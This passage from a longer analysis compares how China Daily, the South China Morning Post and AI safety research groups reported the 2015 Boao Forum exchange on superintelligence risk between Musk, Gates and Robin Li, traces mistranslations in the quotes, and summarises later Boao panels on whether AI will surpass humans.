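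Staying half a step behind suits driverless taxis, because most of their failures are small enough to learn from. It would fail in a fast takeoff, as would the AI companies' habit of solving each problem when they reach it. Li's case for staying half a step behind therefore depends on AI being fairly predictable. Yet when Campbell asked him how AI would change society in ten years, he said he couldn't tell, and that a year earlier he couldn't have imagined how powerful it would look today.

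## How did the Chinese and Western press report it?

Most of the few news reports that are easy to find led with topics other than the danger of AI, such as innovation, Gates's advice to the Chinese government, and Tesla's unsold cars. The fullest quotations on AI safety appeared in April, on the websites of research groups that already worked on the subject.

China Daily, a state-owned English-language newspaper, published Liu's article on the breakfast at 20:40 the same day, about twelve hours after the session ended. The article's opening page describes innovation and technology as a hot topic at the forum and doesn't mention AI, which has its own heading later. The article ends with driverless cars. Liu began the AI section with Musk's answer and left out Li's question, so readers didn't learn that Li had quoted Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, or that Musk had rejected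 it.

The South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, treated AI as a matter of industrial policy. Wan's article opened with Gates's advice on China Brain and his warning about Japan. It also quoted him as saying that "President Xi talks a lot about the importance of innovation". The opening paragraphs don't mention the danger of AI. That was a reasonable choice for a newspaper with many readers in Chinese business, since Li had asked the government for a national project only weeks before and a famous foreigner was now commenting on it.

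Several outlets treated Musk's comments about cars as his main news at Boao. In a second story, Wan reported his complaint that speculators had "misled" Tesla into believing Chinese demand was "extremely high". Many of the buyers were resellers, who cancelled when the cars arrived. Wan took this from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Electrek then described it as "an interesting conversation" between Musk and the South China Morning Post, although the newspaper was relaying Xinhua's quotations. IBTimes UK added that new Model S registrations in China had fallen by 45% between January and February, to 260, according to the research firm JL Warren Capital. Three weeks after the breakfast, just before the Shanghai motor show opened, *Tesla struggling to electrify China car market* (2015) still quoted Musk on the surplus. He had been warning about AI since the previous summer, while the unsold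 cars were a newer story and mattered to Tesla's shareholders.

Electrek made the whole conversation available, but Weintraub's only comment on its content was that it was "obviously interesting subject matter". Readers had to watch the video to learn that it included a discussion of superintelligence.

### The research groups

The Future of Life Institute and the Oxford and Cambridge centres each had a stake in what they quoted, and none was a news organisation. Tegmark quoted Gates but not Musk, choosing Gates's surprise at people who dismissed the problem and his praise for the Future of Life Institute's own grants. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, presented the conversation as one in which Gates had discussed its research, and called Li "Robert". CSER at Cambridge, whose advisers included Musk and Bostrom, printed more of Musk's answer than the other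 two, but called Li "Roblin".

Although the three groups had an interest in the subject, their quotations match the recording much better than China Daily's do. But like China Daily, all three left out Ng's objection, so readers of any of these accounts saw only the agreement between Gates and Musk. Li came closest to voicing a doubt on stage when he quoted Ng, so the omission also removed the best clue to what Li might have thought.

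These accounts were not all independent. 33rd Square, a technology blog, introduced the nuclear analogy on 20 April in almost the same words as the Future of Humanity Institute. One probably copied the other, or both copied a third text. The blog added Gates's argument about learning, with long quotations, and credited Adam Ford as its source.

These reports are too few to support a comparison between "the Chinese press" and "the Western press". China Daily and the South China Morning Post both publish in English, and they covered the same breakfast quite differently. Searches found no reports of the AI exchange by Xinhua, People's Daily, Sina, Tencent or Reuters, but that is weak evidence about what they published in 2015. Xinhua had access to the breakfast, because Liu's article includes a Xinhua photograph of Gates there. It is unclear whether Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal or the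 Chinese business publisher Caixin covered the exchange.

### China Daily's quotations and the recording

China Daily's quotations often differ from the recording, even though Musk and Gates spoke English and the paper publishes in English. Some of the differences change the meaning.

Liu quotes Musk as beginning, "I'm not saying it is beyond human imagination." On the recording, Musk says nearly the opposite. He tells Li that a digital superintelligence wouldn't just be at the human level, and would soon be far beyond anything people could imagine. The printed version keeps most of the ideas in his sentence but applies the "not" to the wrong one.

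Liu's version omits the word "nuclear", which makes Musk's nuclear analogy hard to recognise. It changes his dangerous weapon to "the arms" and his meltdown to a "disaster". It also leaves out his call for vastly more effort on safety than on advancing AI, the part that a government or a company would have found difficult to agree with. It keeps only the points that AI may be good or bad and that safety is necessary, which hardly anyone would dispute, including Li.

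China Daily also quotes Musk as saying, "Our direction is right." On the recording, he says that taking longer to develop AI is right if being careful requires it. He then warns against rushing headlong into something people don't understand, which China Daily rendered as "we'd better not enter into an unknown field". The first mistranslation makes him sound more satisfied with AI research than he was, and the second makes him sound more opposed to it.

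China Daily misquotes Gates too, reporting that he said, "Elon has invested in the development of AI, which is very good." On the recording, he says that Musk has put up some money to get work going on the problem, and calls that "absolutely fantastic". He doesn't name the grant programme, so a reporter who hadn't heard of it might naturally have assumed he meant investment in AI itself, which Musk had also made. But the mistake turns Gates's praise for safety research into praise for building AI faster, which Li hadn't asked about.

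The largest error is in China Daily, which attributes Gates's argument for a fast takeoff to Musk. In its version, Gates mentions Bostrom's book and then reports that Musk had earlier said, "we have chosen some of the mathematical models of the evolution of man". The quotation continues with silicon, knowledge and the internet, and ends with a hope of building AI on that basis. These are recognisably pieces of the argument that Gates makes himself on the recording, and 33rd Square describes him pointing at his own head as he talks about the slow computer that the human learning algorithm runs on. China Daily also omits his conclusion that the machine would be superhuman almost at once, so his warning about how suddenly the danger might come reads like a plan for making AI.

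Translation into Chinese and back is a likely cause. The best evidence is that in Liu's version, Musk wants to promote the "safety" of AI and then says that "security is required and necessary", whereas on the recording he says "safety" each time. Chinese has a single common word, *anquan*, for both, so someone translating from Chinese would have to choose between them. "Arms" for "weapon" has a similar explanation, since *wuqi* can mean either. Large conferences in China usually provide interpreters, and a reporter who worked from the Chinese version would have had to translate the speakers' words back into English. One interpreter may also speak for several people on stage, which might be why Musk was credited with Gates's argument.

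The whole route, including that last step, is a guess. Hurried notes could explain the missing words and perhaps the misplaced "not", though they explain "security" less well. A Chinese text with the same mistakes would be much stronger evidence, but none has turned up.

It is less likely that a state newspaper softened the warning deliberately. Most of the changes make AI sound safer, but the line about unknown fields makes it sound less safe, and Liu kept Musk's statement that AI might bring disaster. The Boao organisers had also advertised the danger in the description of their own "Devil, or Angel?" panel. An editor who wanted to remove the warning could have cut the whole AI passage and kept the one on driverless cars.

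The faulty wording was still being published in 2019, four years after the recording and better quotations had appeared online. That year Erfolg Magazin, a German business magazine, used a photograph of Gates at the breakfast with an article about a new Netflix series on his life. The English caption repeats China Daily's quotations from Musk almost exactly, along with Gates's supposed praise for "the development of AI".

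### Gates's recommendation of the book

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute quoted Gates from the breakfast, "I highly recommend this book", as the first endorsement on its page for *Superintelligence*. Musk's endorsement came second, and the third was from Nils Nilsson, who had worked on AI since the 1960s and was the only one of the three with a research career in the field.

The quotation is fair to what Gates said, and on stage he plainly meant that people should take the book's subject seriously. But he only recommended the book to the audience. He didn't go through Bostrom's arguments or say which ones he accepted, so the endorsement doesn't show that he agreed with the book as a whole. It is better evidence that a well-known technologist thought the subject respectable, which mattered a good deal in 2015 to people who worked on it.

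Musk's endorsement on the same page comes from his August 2014 tweet. It includes his advice to be "super careful with AI" but leaves out the comparison with nuclear weapons that followed, which had been the most quoted part. The institute's description of the book is almost as dramatic. It compares humanity under a superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on themselves, and includes the question of how to make an intelligence explosion survivable.

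### The forum's later panels

The Boao Forum went on discussing whether machines would surpass people, and its research institute published short official summaries. On 24 March 2016, a presenter from the state broadcaster CCTV chaired a televised debate that began with whether AI would be smarter than humans by 2045. Nine days earlier, DeepMind's AlphaGo program had finished beating the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The four panellists who thought AI would be smarter by 2045, and perhaps sooner, pointed to its speed of calculation and its growing ability to teach itself, according to the Boao Forum for Asia. Their examples included AlphaGo and software that marked Chinese and English compositions better than teachers did.

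Goertzel went furthest, as he thought AI could take over any job and that its ultimate use would be to let AI programs write AI. This is close to the self-improvement that worried Musk, but Goertzel was in favour of it.

The two who disagreed were Hsiao-Wuen Hon of Microsoft and Wang Xiaochuan, whose company Sogou competed with Baidu in search. They said a board game has clear rules and results, while the real world is full of badly defined problems. They also said people would still set a machine's objectives, however much it could calculate. The first point is a serious reason to doubt that skill at Go would soon carry over to everything else. The second doesn't answer Bostrom's worry that a machine could pursue the objective people gave it in ways they didn't foresee.

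When the panel discussed whether AI might one day rule people, everyone agreed that humans shouldn't treat it as a competitor. Some wanted AI to become part of human life only if people kept control of it. Others thought it might help keep order and protect people from disasters. That view is more trusting of superior machines than anything either guest said at the 2015 breakfast, and the summary includes no proposal for making the machines trustworthy.

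A year later, Baidu's president, Zhang Yaqin, sat on a panel called "Dialogue with Scientists". The English summary, Boao Forum for Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists as a key point that AI replacing people happens only in science fiction films and is "impossible in reality in today's world". The Chinese version, Boao Forum for Asia's *人工智能* (2017), again differs, stating that replacement still exists only in science fiction films and *cannot yet* be achieved. The Chinese wording leaves open much more clearly that a machine could replace people later, though the English does limit its claim to "today's world".

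The key point also overstates how much the panel agreed. It fits the views of Lu Bai, a professor at Tsinghua University, who answered "absolutely not" because machines lacked emotions and advanced cognition, and Wang, who said that people are stupid but machines are more so. But the Stanford physicist Shoucheng Zhang expected machine learning to reach the human level of "recognition" in time, and Goertzel said AI was already moving from narrow to general abilities. Zhang Yaqin thought breakthroughs would come from combining digital and biological intelligence. The summary doesn't report his opinion on the danger of AI, so it adds no evidence on whether Baidu's leaders shared Ng's scepticism.

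That evening, nineteen guests met for a round table on the year 2045, including Goertzel, Hon, Wang, Lu, a Tencent vice-president and the science fiction writer Hao Jingfang. Boao Forum for Asia's *2045 请回答* (2017), whose title means roughly "2045, please answer", lists brain-computer interfaces and implanted chips as possible developments. Its main points include that AI is unlikely to acquire self-awareness or emotions, or to become a true living thing. Four of the six debaters in 2016 had been hopeful about machine consciousness, but most of the round-table guests were different people, so the two summaries don't show that anyone changed their mind. An unconscious machine would not have reassured Musk or Gates, since neither had based his warning at the breakfast on machines having feelings.
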